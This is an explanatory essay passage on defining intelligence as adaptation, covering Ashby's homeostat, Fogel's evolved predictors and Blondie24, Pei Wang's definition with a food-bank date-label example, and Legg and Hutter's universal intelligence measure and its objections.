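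Adding parts to the machine causes similar trouble. Ashby used random numbers to represent how strongly the variables in a system affect each other, then calculated whether each system would be stable. About one in four systems with two variables is stable. His results suggested that large systems connected at random are rarely stable, and he concluded that a homeostat with a hundred units instead of four would have practically no chance of adapting. By his count, the human brain has about 10 billion nerve cells, yet an infant almost always develops an adult's abilities within twenty years.

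Ashby's solution was to let parts of the system adapt separately. By his figures, twenty separate searches of one second each take only twenty seconds, even one after another. But the parts can't always be separate. A learner driver may steer towards the pavement when changing gear, because the two activities aren't yet independent, as they should be. Steering does have to stay connected to watching the road. Ashby therefore proposed machines in which many variables stay constant for much of the time, so that the parts could work independently at some moments and together at others.

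A definition of intelligence as adaptation has to take speed into account. Ashby wrote that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure," and a system that could adapt to anything, but only after billions of years, would not be intelligent in any useful sense.

### Evolving a machine that predicts

A search can go faster if it keeps partial successes and builds on them, as natural selection does. Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh used this idea in their 1966 book *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*. They thought intelligent behaviour combined predicting the environment with using those predictions to respond suitably. For example, a driver who predicts that a parked car is about to pull out can brake in time.

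For their experiments, they reduced the environment to a sequence of symbols and had a program predict the next one. The program contained a small population of finite state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a few internal states. Its state and the symbol it has just received determine which symbol it predicts next and which state it moves to. The states give it a little memory, so it can respond to the same symbol differently at different times.

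Here is a short round of the procedure. Suppose the sequence repeats 0, 1, 1, and the record so far is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The population starts with three copies of a machine that has two states, A and B, and begins in A:

- In state A, after a 0 it predicts 1 and stays in A. After a 1 it predicts 0 and moves to B.
- In state B, it predicts the opposite of the symbol it has just received and moves to A.

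This machine always predicts the opposite of the last symbol, so it goes wrong whenever a 1 follows a 1. It gets four of the six predictions right. The program now makes a changed copy, or offspring, of each of the three machines:

- One offspring predicts 1 instead of 0 when it receives a 1 in state A. It gets all six right.
- Another predicts 0 instead of 1 when it receives a 0 in state A. It gets two right.
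- The last stays in B, instead of moving to A, when it receives a 1 in state B. It gets four right.

| Symbol received | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next symbol | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original machine's prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best offspring's prediction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program compares all six machines and keeps the best three, the perfect one and two that scored four, as parents for the next round. After every five rounds, the best machine predicts a symbol not yet in the record.

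Two machines that are wrong a third of the time can be worth keeping because the sequence might change. If it changed to 0, 1, 0, 1, they would predict it perfectly, while the machine that predicted the old sequence perfectly would be wrong after every 1.

Fogel, Angeline and Fogel look back on these experiments in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines* and report that each kind of change was equally likely. The experimenters could also choose any payoff for right and wrong predictions. Someone forecasting floods, for instance, could penalize a missed flood far more than a false alarm.

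In the 1966 experiments, the program also predicted sequences of symbols as well as graduate students did, or slightly better, according to David Fogel in *Evolving Solutions that are Competitive with Humans*. This is impressive for such simple machines, although predicting symbols is a small part of what people can do.

No individual machine in the population learns, because its rules stay the same from its creation until the program discards it. The program as a whole changes through experience within its lifetime, and predicts better as a result. So the process is adaptation when we describe the program, and evolutionary adaptation when we describe the machines inside it.

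### What David Fogel's definition excludes

David Fogel, Lawrence's son, continued this work and gave the best-known engineering definition of intelligence as adaptation. In the version from his book *Blondie24*, which Watts quotes in *Intelligent Information Systems*, Fogel describes a decision-making system's intelligence as its ability "to adapt its behavior to meet its goals in a range of environments".

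Fogel uses "decision" to mean a way of allocating available resources when more than one allocation is possible. This excludes a rock rolling down a hill, which has no alternatives. He thought decisions would be pointless without a goal, so his definition of intelligence also requires goals. This requirement excludes changes that serve no purpose, such as an iron gate rusting in the rain.

The words "adapt its behavior" exclude systems that perform well but never change. Fogel's example was Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He considered it no more intelligent than a calculator or a hammer. He blamed the Turing test for encouraging people to build such machines by leading them to care only about the end result. Fogel argued that a computer doesn't become intelligent by convincing an interrogator that it is, just as a man doesn't become a woman by convincing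 an interrogator that he is one.

Finally, the phrase "in a range of environments" excludes a system that can adjust to only one kind of situation. Fogel didn't say how wide the range has to be, so the definition works better for comparing systems than for classifying them as intelligent or unintelligent.

Fogel's best-known program is a good test of the definition. He and Kumar Chellapilla evolved neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, to play checkers. Each network rated board positions, and the program kept the networks that earned the most points over a series of games. The networks received no information about which games they had won. After 840 generations, the best network, Blondie24, ranked in the top 500 of more than 120,000 people on a gaming website. The evolving population had adapted, but the finished network played only checkers and no longer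 changed. By Fogel's definition, then, the process that produced Blondie24 is better described as intelligent than Blondie24 is. Fogel presented Blondie24 as only a step towards machines that might adapt as widely as people do.

Fogel applied the same reasoning to nature. Some frogs and insects have poison or camouflage that protects them from predators, but no individual frog invented its poison. He concluded that the intelligent organism is the whole evolving line of frogs. This differs greatly from ordinary usage, since a species could be highly intelligent even if all its members were stupid. But one can accept the wording of his definition and still apply it only to individuals that learn.

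### Are intelligence and adaptation the same thing?

In the 1990s, some engineers in a field called computational intelligence came close to defining intelligence as adaptation. The field combined neural networks, evolutionary programs and fuzzy systems. A fuzzy system uses rules about matters of degree, such as "if the room is fairly warm, turn the heating down a little."

James Bezdek, who tried to define computational intelligence in 1992, described the debate over its definition in *IEEE Systems, Man, & Cybernetics Magazine* (2016). Russell Eberhart thought "adaptation" was arguably the best word for what these systems do, and that calling computational intelligence and adaptation "synonymous" was not much of a stretch. David Fogel criticized Bezdek's definition and argued that any definition containing the word "intelligence" had to include evolutionary adaptation. In their textbook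 *Computational Intelligence* (2011), Eberhart and Yuhui Shi made the more modest claim that adaptation plays an important role in the field.

The engineers' view makes sense given the problems they worked on. IEEE's *Computational Intelligence* contrasts the field with older AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules. Engineers often turned to the newer methods because they didn't know what the rules should be. Walter Karplus, who led IEEE's Neural Networks Council, said in 1996 that computational intelligence substitutes intensive computation for insight into how a system works. If the designer can't supply the answer, the program has to find it by improving on its own attempts.

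Eberhart and James Kennedy's particle swarm method is an example. It works like a group of people searching for the lowest point in a foggy valley. Each person remembers the lowest place they have stood, and everyone knows the lowest place anyone has found. They keep walking, with some randomness, towards both. The program uses numbers in place of walkers. *Particle Swarm Optimization* (Eberhart, 2007) describes such swarm intelligence as roughly "collective adaptation".

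Eberhart and Shi tested whether a swarm could track the lowest point as it moved. In one test, the point moved by 0.5 in each of three dimensions, and the swarm could then check 2,000 points. Its remaining error was about a hundred-millionth or less. One earlier evolutionary method had an error of about a thousandth, and another had an error between a hundredth and a tenth.

These results are good evidence that swarms can adapt, but weaker evidence that adaptation is the same as intelligence. Few people would call a program intelligent just because it can follow the lowest point of a curve. And a fuzzy heating controller whose rules never change counts as computational intelligence, even though it doesn't adapt.

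It also isn't clear that "computational intelligence" was meant as a theory of intelligence. Bezdek's article cites Bart Craenen and A. E. Eiben, who found no commonly accepted definition of the term. Bezdek thought it had spread partly as a buzzword that helped researchers sell papers and grant proposals. Eberhart's claim is therefore more convincing as a description of a group of methods than as an account of intelligence in people or bees.

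### The designer's share

The homeostat found the settings at which it came to rest, but Ashby decided that the magnets should stay near the centre, that 45 degrees was too far, and how long the switches should wait. He wrote that if the limits are in the wrong place, an ultrastable system may pursue the wrong goal, or do nothing while its essential variables approach a dangerous level.

He compared such a machine to a seven-year-old girl born unable to feel pain. She had broken her arm without complaining, and her mother sometimes smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. She seemed normal in every other way, but without pain she had no signal to change what she was doing. Evolution gives most children that signal, but a machine's designer has to provide it.

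The right essential variables are not always obvious. Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006) describes a robot that moves towards light and adapts when someone swaps left and right in its vision. Its essential variables are the activity levels of its artificial neurons, not its distance from the light. Restoring those levels helps only if it also restores the robot's steering, so something has to link the two.

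Programs that evolve need similar help from their designers. Eberhart states that a predefined fitness function, a rule for scoring each attempt, measures how well a particle is doing. In his tests with the moving target, the designers also had the program reset the swarm's stored best points when the target moved, so that old points would not lead the swarm back to the wrong place.

Fogel emphasized that Blondie24 learned without human expertise about checkers. However, the early networks were only as good as "Class B" players after 100 generations. The networks reached expert level after the researchers changed the inputs to reflect the board's two dimensions and let evolution run for 840 generations. Since they changed both, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

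The range of environments a system can cope with also depends on what we choose to count as one environment. A checkers program can cope with an enormous range if each board position counts as a different environment, but with only one if the whole game does.

In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby argued that people and computers both show intelligence by selecting appropriately, and that neither can do so better than chance without receiving and processing information. When a machine succeeds, we can therefore ask where the information came from. The homeostat gets some of it from its own failures and the rest from the person who set its limits. Two autopilots may recover equally quickly from reversed controls, but if the designer of one expected the reversal and built in a switch to correct it, only the other had to find the solution itself.

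## What does it mean to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources?

If a plane's controls are reversed and the autopilot's designer never expected it, the autopilot has to cope before the plane hits the ground, without information about what went wrong. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks intelligence matters in situations like this. Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings when it has to work with "insufficient knowledge and resources".

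Wang means that the system's knowledge and resources are insufficient for the problems it has to deal with. A system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has what it needs to carry out that procedure, mainly time. People have both when they add up a restaurant bill, but neither when they choose a career, because there is no perfect procedure and trying every job would take several lifetimes. People constantly face problems like this, and most get by without solving them perfectly. Wang thinks the ability to do so is what we call intelligence.

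Wang answers the objection that anyone who solves a problem must have had enough knowledge to solve it. He says the knowledge was insufficient when the person started, which is when it mattered. He accepts that people have all they need for many simple tasks, such as tying their shoes, but his condition describes their overall situation, not every task.

### Finite, in real time and open

Wang requires an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open.

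A finite system can store only so much and work only so fast. Every physical machine meets this condition, but Wang also wants the system to manage its own limits. *Intelligence under restriction*, a section of his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, gives the example of saving a file to a full disk. The computer leaves you to decide what to delete, whereas your own memory discards most of what you hear without anyone choosing.

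Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer is worth less than an early one. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds gives no answer after two and no better answer after seven. By contrast, a doctor in an emergency room can give a rough opinion at once and a better one after ten minutes, and may have to leave halfway through if someone sicker arrives.

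An open system accepts any information or task that comes in a form it can process. A system that reads only English may ignore a letter in Chinese, but it can't reject an English sentence for contradicting what it already believes, or a request because nobody has taught it what to do. It must make a reasonable attempt at each task, even if it fails.

Openness makes Wang's condition stricter than the more familiar idea of bounded rationality. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon used that term for how people choose with limited time and information. Wang points out that limited resources can still be sufficient. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but it has enough for every sum it accepts. It shows an error for the rest, so it never has to adapt to them, and the same is true of any system that can reject hard tasks.

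### A sorting program and a learning system

Suppose a food bank gives out boxes in order of use-by date, soonest first. Each label shows two numbers, and so far every supplier has put the day before the month. The food bank is trying out two computers. One runs an ordinary sorting program, and the other runs a simple learning system that records the order each supplier uses and assumes that a new supplier puts the day first. Then a box arrives from a new supplier with the label 04/25.

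The sorting program looks for the 25th month. Depending on its code, it either stops with an error or puts the box in the wrong place, and it will do the same with every such label. The learning system also starts by reading the first number as the day. When that fails, it reads the first number as the month, gets 25 April, and records that this supplier puts the month first.

The next day the same supplier sends a box labelled 05/06. The sorting program reads this as 5 June. The learning system reads it as 6 May and sends the box out a month earlier. If this box had arrived before the other one, the learning system would also have read the label as 5 June, so its answer to the same problem depends on its experience.

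The programmer could add a rule that swaps the numbers whenever the month is above 12. The program would then read 04/25 correctly but would still get 05/06 wrong. To fix that, the programmer would have to make the program remember what each supplier did before, which would turn it into the learning system.

*Intelligence defined*, another section of Wang's book, uses the term "instinctive system" for anything that always gives the same solution to the same problem. The term covers conventional programs as well as simple animals with fixed responses. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is therefore an ability that never changes, however impressive it is.

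The learning system still isn't intelligent by his definition, because it can adapt to only one kind of surprise. If a volunteer asks it to set aside the boxes without nuts, it can't begin. It also can't choose which suppliers to forget when its memory is full, or produce a rough order when the van has to leave early. Ashby's homeostat falls short of the definition for similar reasons. It can find new settings when someone reverses its wiring, but nobody can give it a new task.

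### Trying to adapt and succeeding

Now suppose the new supplier buys a different printer and starts putting the day first, so the next label that reads 05/06 means 5 June. The learning system reads it as 6 May, and the sorting program, which has learned nothing, reads it correctly.

Wang says that adaptation "refers to the attempt, not the consequence", whereas in the usual sense a change counts as adaptation only if it leaves the system better off. He judges an adjustment by the experience the system had at the time, so the learning system was still adapting when it read the label as 6 May.

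His reason is that no system can learn from the future. *Intelligence as adaptation*, also from his book, cites the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that nothing guarantees that the future will resemble the past. We can't even show that it probably will, since our evidence about what is probable also comes from the past. If adaptation required success, whether the learning system had adapted on Tuesday would depend on whether the supplier bought a printer on Wednesday. We often judge people in Wang's way too. A doctor who prescribes the drug the evidence favours has made an intelligent choice, even if the patient has an allergy that no test could have revealed.

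Not every attempt counts as adaptation, however. A system that chose between the two readings by tossing a coin would change, but its experience would not support the change. Deciding what experience does support is difficult. The learning system revised its conclusion about the supplier after a single label, while a more cautious system might have waited for five in case the first was a misprint. We can't tell from Wang's definition which system adapts better, and comparing their results seems the obvious way to find out. Crosby and Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept much of the definition but suggest that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role.

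Wang himself relies on results when he describes degrees of intelligence. *Intelligence as adaptation* suggests graphing how well a system solves problems over time and taking the slope as its intelligence. A program that always solves 90 problems out of 100 has a slope of zero. By this measure, one that has gone from 10 to 20 in a month is more intelligent, although much less useful. But the graph measures success rather than effort. When the supplier changed printers, the learning system's line went down, even though by Wang's account it was adapting just as before.

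He does not think that intelligence is always an advantage. Learning is worthwhile only when the world changes, but slowly enough that past experience is still some use. If suppliers never changed their labels, the sorting program would be simpler and faster, and a misprint couldn't mislead it about later boxes. If they picked an order at random every morning, the learning system's records wouldn't help.

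### What the definition excludes

Wang's definition excludes evolution, because the changes that evolution selects among don't come from experience. Fogel thought a whole evolving line of frogs was intelligent, but Wang would say it is not.

The definition also excludes any program that solves a problem by following a known procedure, including one that checks every possibility. This explains the AI effect, in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it. Many AI researchers complain that this denies them credit, but Wang thinks it is fair. Before anyone has solved a problem, nobody has sufficient knowledge, so the researchers who find a procedure for solving it need intelligence. Once a programmer has written down a procedure that a computer has the resources to run, the program can solve the problem by computation, without being intelligent.

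Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a less clear case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model can respond to new instructions and examples after its release although its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same. If you tell a chatbot that a supplier puts the month first in dates, it may read the next label correctly. It will have lost this information in a new conversation unless the software around it has saved a note. Whether a language model counts as adapting therefore depends on whether we are judging the model alone, which is fixed, or the model together with its conversation and notes, which changes with experience.

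The most surprising exclusion from Wang's definition of intelligence is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would do better than any other. Marcus Hutter designed it to get as much reward as possible. It considers every computable description of its environment that fits what it has observed, and treats simpler descriptions as more likely. Nobody could build AIXI, because this would take unlimited computation. It doesn't meet Wang's definition because it never runs short of resources.

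Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if someone discovered a new kind of computer vastly more powerful than ours, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they had so much power. Similarly, if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

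The example of the powerful computer is a weak objection to Wang's definition. He asks only that resources be insufficient for what the system might have to do, and an open system could receive tasks that are too hard for even an extremely fast machine. The rat is a stronger objection, because *Intelligence defined* states that, all else being equal, a system that uses its resources more efficiently is more intelligent, which seems to put the rat above the human. Wang could drop this rule for comparing systems and keep the rest of his definition, since a rat and a human both have too little time and knowledge.

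Wang also has a good argument against AIXI. Every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or not, and people don't usually consider checking every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem. He agrees that every theory has to simplify, but he thinks AIXI leaves out the resource limits that make intelligence necessary. An economist can simplify household budgeting by pretending there are only three things to buy, but not by pretending the household has infinite money, because then it wouldn't need a budget.

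One can accept this argument without accepting Wang's view of instinct. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) also includes finite energy, time and memory in its definition of intelligence, but it allows a system's useful internal structure to be "learned or evolved". A spider's inborn ability to build webs could therefore contribute to its intelligence, whereas Wang considers such instinct the opposite of intelligence.

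### How many people agree

*Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018) reports preliminary results from a survey about definitions of intelligence. According to Chen, Wang's definition was the most popular of nine, and 56 percent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with it. In another count, based on 567 responses, the figure was 58.6 percent. The figures may differ only because the counts were made at different times.

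Chen describes the respondents as experts, including researchers and AI engineers, but the survey was open to other people too. Lewis wrote in *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"* that people could answer anonymously, and asked them to pass the invitation on to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested. Monett and Lewis describe the answers more cautiously, as coming from "a cross sector of professionals".

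The 567 researchers who answered the survey chose to do so, and people who enjoy arguing about the definition of intelligence may have unusual views about it. We therefore can't use their answers to estimate the opinion of the whole field to within about four percentage points, as we could with a random sample of that size. A person can also agree with several definitions, so the 58.6 percent who agreed with Wang's may accept rival definitions too, and the other 41.4 percent don't necessarily prefer one. Some of his supporters may not have realized that, under his definition, even the best chess program in the world has no intelligence if it never learns.

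Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) conducted a more recent survey of researchers, *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models*, and received complete responses from 303 people in fields including machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience. Respondents agreed most on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria of intelligence. This supports including adaptation in a definition, but it is weaker support for defining intelligence as adaptation alone.

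### Two revised versions

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, considers Wang's definition the most important one so far but finds the word "adaptation" too loose, since even sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket. Thórisson (2020) therefore proposed "discretionarily constrained adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources," which is also the title of his article.

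"Discretionarily constrained" means that the system itself, or someone else, can freely add conditions to how it adapts. You can ask a person to do the dishes without breaking them, or to finish them before noon. People also set their own conditions, as when a teacher decides to grade papers in the morning to leave the afternoon free for writing. By contrast, nobody can require evolution to produce a faster antelope by a certain date without making it thinner.

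Thórisson also thinks that intelligent systems need reasoning, because they don't have time to test every idea. If someone claims that a pair of rollerblades will let you walk through walls, you can dismiss the claim without trying them on, since you know that solid objects don't pass through each other and that shoes are unlikely to change that.

Wang had already excluded evolution and sand by requiring that changes come from one system's experience. Thórisson's version adds flexibility about goals. The learning system at the food bank can change how it reads dates, but you can't tell it to put heavy boxes at the bottom. Wang's requirement of openness arguably covers this, but Thórisson puts it in the definition itself, where readers are less likely to miss it.

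Bowen Xu, who works in the same department as Wang, tried to find a definition that most researchers could accept. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) replaces "insufficient" resources with "limited" ones, and defines intelligence as the capability to adapt to an environment using limited computational resources. General intelligence is the capability to do this in an open environment, where future events may contradict what the system has learned and the range of problems isn't fixed in advance. Xu considers general intelligence almost the same as what Wang calls intelligence.

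Changing "insufficient" to "limited" makes the definition cover much of ordinary machine learning. A neural network that learns to recognize cats has limited resources but only has to handle pictures. Wang would say that it isn't intelligent, while Xu would say that it is intelligent but not generally so. Xu adds that such a system typically shows intelligence only during training, and shows none when its makers later test it without letting it learn. This is a strange result, because the network is best at recognizing cats after training, when it is no longer intelligent by Xu's definition.

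Xu also changes what "adapt" means by requiring a system's performance to tend to improve when its environment is relatively stable. This seems better than Wang's appeal to effort alone. The learning system at the food bank passes because it improves while the supplier sticks to one order, and the change of printer doesn't count against it. A system that kept trying but never improved, even in a stable environment, would fail.

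Xu's consensus is less complete than it looks. He says that intelligence can be viewed as "a collection of principles", but leaves researchers to decide what those principles are. They might include reasoning, planning, a theory of how brain cells form connections, or nothing at all. Researchers can therefore all accept this definition and still disagree about whether intelligence requires reasoning.

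### How well it meets Wang's own criteria

Wang wanted a definition to be simple, similar to ordinary usage, fruitful and exact. His own is short, but Thórisson warns that shortness can be a fault in the early stages of a science, because a compact definition may omit something essential and lead researchers to study something else. Its main words, such as "insufficient", also need a lot of explanation.

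The definition mostly matches ordinary usage. It applies to people, to animals that learn and possibly to groups, and it excludes sorting programs. Chen objects that definitions based on adaptation also include viruses that infect several species, and tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and high pressure. Wang's definition doesn't include tardigrades, because their toughness comes from evolution and not from an individual's experience. Chen also argues that adaptation means responding to present conditions, so it can't account for planning. But Wang describes adaptation as using past experience to predict future situations, which is much of what planning involves. The definition differs from ordinary usage mainly because it doesn't count skill as intelligence. Many people would call a program intelligent for solving problems that no human can solve, whether or not it ever learns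 anything more.

Wang points to NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which he designed to follow the definition, as evidence that the definition is fruitful. NARS has general rules for drawing conclusions, with no built-in procedure for chess or sorting boxes, and it measures how well its experience so far supports each belief. It can't follow every line of thought to the end, so it divides its time among its tasks by priority. Wang reports that attention and forgetting result from this without separate programming, and that NARS reproduces several human biases. If so, the definition helps explain why a reasonable system with too little time would make some of the mistakes people make.

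This is progress, but it comes from one research programme. Xu acknowledges the huge success of machine learning, most of which did not depend on Wang's definition. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang set out to mark the boundaries of AI as a field but instead offered a theory of intelligence. That is a fair complaint about the title of Wang's article, but it matters less for explication, because Carnap wanted explicated concepts to lead to theories.

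Exactness is the hardest criterion for Wang to meet. His definition depends on whether a system gives the same solution to the same problem, so we have to know what counts as the same problem. If the problem is the label 05/06, the learning system gives different answers at different times. But if the problem is the label together with every label that came before it, the learning system always gives the same answer, just as the sorting program does. Wang accepts that an adaptive computer's behaviour over its whole life may be fully determined by its initial state and its experience. He counts only the present task as the problem, which is a natural choice, but it is a choice about how to describe the computer and doesn't change how the computer works.

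It is also hard to say how intelligent a system is. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we can sometimes compare two things without being able to measure either, because there may be no natural unit. One system might adapt faster while another copes with more kinds of information, and then it isn't clear which is more intelligent. For comparable systems, *Intelligence defined* proposes scoring each one by the share of the others it is more intelligent than. A system that is more intelligent than three out of four others gets 3/4. If someone then builds four less intelligent ones, its score rises to 7/8, although the system hasn't changed.

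## How can adaptation be added up across many environments?

A score that depends on which other machines exist is a poor guide to the machine itself, and IQ scores have the same weakness. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute measure that could apply to a human, a fly or a program that makes predictions. They began with an informal definition, based on what experts had said about human intelligence. By this definition, an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals "in a wide range of environments".

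David Fogel had also asked for success in "a range of environments", but hadn't said how to combine the results. An agent may do well in one environment and badly in another. To give it a single score, someone has to decide how much each environment counts.

### From a sentence to a sum

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent is whatever we are testing. It sends actions to its environment, and the environment sends back observations and rewards, which are numbers that show how good the agent's situation is. Legg and Hutter use rewards because we can't explain a task in words to a dog or to most machines, but we can give the dog a biscuit when it does what we want.

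One of their examples is a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, "one" is the best guess, and it is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads nine times out of ten, two heads come up in 81 percent of rounds and one head in only 18 percent. A player who keeps count and switches to "two" will win far more than a player who sticks with "one".

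The measure scores only reward, but an agent has to learn to score well on it. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, and behaviour that suits one environment will usually fail in others. To do well in most of them, it has to find out which one it is in and adjust. It also has to do this fairly quickly, because it loses reward while it is finding out.

How quickly an agent should adapt is a matter of judgement. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the hasty agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but the explorer catches up after 640 rounds and stays ahead from then on. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a time limit for every task, so they required instead that the total reward from any environment never exceed 1. Each environment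 spreads that reward over time in its own way, so the hasty agent scores higher in some environments and the explorer in others.

The full measure, which they call universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for every computable environment, which is every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe. Such environments can involve chance, as the coin game does.
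- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over the effects of chance. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A bit is a single 0 or 1.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. An environment with a 2-bit program has a weight of 1/4, and every extra bit halves the weight.

K measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a string of a trillion zeros by repeating one instruction. A string of a trillion coin tosses is far more complex, because almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it.

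There are infinitely many computable environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't weight them all equally. If each had the same weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity. Instead, they halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it, which keeps the total at or below 1.

Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. People who answer 10 are assuming that the simpler rule is correct. Legg and Hutter think this is the intelligent thing to do, so they chose weights that reward it with a higher score on average.

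Intelligence doesn't always help. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" You soon learn that "yes" wins the note, but you can't know that he will shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. Someone less intelligent might miss the pattern, say "no" in that round and live. Adding up results over many environments makes this kind of luck matter less, which partly addresses Pei Wang's concern that we shouldn't judge adaptation by how things happen to turn out.

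Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that the weights rest on a confusion between answers and questions. A short program is a better answer because it is a simpler explanation, but here the programs are the questions, and longer ones are arguably harder. A teacher who prefers simple proofs wouldn't give the most marks for the easiest problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of testing decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

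Legg and Hutter can reply that complex environments aren't always difficult. An environment could have extremely complicated rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. But this doesn't show that success in a simple environment deserves more credit.

### When a specialist beats a generalist

The weights can have surprising effects even with only three environments. Suppose a specialist succeeds completely in environment A and fails in B and C, while a generalist gets half the possible reward in all three.

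| | A | B | C | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, in bits | 2 | 3 | 5 | |
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.203 |

The specialist scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. The generalist scores 1/2 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.203. The specialist therefore ranks higher, even though the definition requires success in a wide range of environments.

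In the full measure, a generalist would also score some points in the infinitely many environments missing from the table. Their combined weight could be as much as about 0.59, which might be enough to put the generalist ahead. But the formula rewards breadth only to the extent that the extra environments carry weight.

*Universal Intelligence* uses the chess computer Deep Blue to show that the measure gives specialists low scores. Chess has little weight because describing its rules takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A very simple learner would score higher. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it tries something at random.

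Legg and Hutter then improve this learner step by step. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The simple learner can't discover this because its table doesn't include its own last action, but a learner with a longer memory can. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a much larger reward on the way down. Only a learner that looks two steps ahead will choose to climb. Each learner can adapt to more than the one before it and generally scores higher.

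The ranking is sensible, but Deep Blue does badly partly because chess is complicated. A machine that could play only noughts and crosses would be just as narrow, but its one game would count for more because it is simpler.

### Whose programs are short?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language had a single command for "play chess", the shortest description of chess would be very short. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program and whose language fixes the value of K.

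If we switch to another reference machine, on which A needs 5 bits and C needs only 2, the specialist's score falls from 0.25 to 1/32, or about 0.031. The generalist still gets about 0.203 and is now far ahead, even though neither agent has changed.

By a well-known theorem, switching reference machines can add no more than the length of a translator to any K, because the new machine can run programs written for the old one if it first runs the translator. A few hundred bits is a small change to a K in the millions, but each added bit halves an environment's weight. In our example, each K changed by at most 3 bits, which multiplied or divided a weight by as much as eight and reversed the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if we stick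 to simple reference machines.

Hibbard showed how much an unrestricted choice of reference machine can affect the result. For any environment, such as chess, we can design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment and every program for anything else must begin with a long row of zeros. Chess then gets a weight of 1/2. If the row has more than ten zeros, all the other environments together get less than a thousandth. An agent's universal intelligence is then almost exactly half its score at chess, and Deep Blue is close to the most intelligent agent possible by this measure.

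Hutter himself later helped to prove a worse result, that some choices of weights make the theoretical agent AIXI behave absurdly (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). AIXI gets the highest possible score when its beliefs and the measure use the same reference machine. It takes its starting beliefs about which environments are likely from the weights.

Suppose AIXI has two levers and starts with a strong belief that pulling the right one will permanently end all reward. The left lever gives a small reward, so AIXI keeps pulling it and never gets evidence against its belief, which is only about what happens if it pulls the right one. It will try the right lever only if it expects almost no reward from the left one. Leike and Hutter call such beliefs a dogmatic prior, and they proved that one exists for any routine a computer could follow. Such a prior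 could make AIXI stick to a routine that correctly predicts only every third symbol in a string of 0s and 1s, which is worse than guessing.

The same trick works on the measure:

- If AIXI has a dogmatic prior and we score it with ordinary weights, its score can come as close as we like to the lowest possible.
- If AIXI has ordinary beliefs and we change the weights in the measure, its score can fall almost to 0 while other agents score almost 1. We only have to give nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first move for ever and rewards any other first move.
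- With suitable weights, an agent that does nothing at all can come as close as we like to the top.

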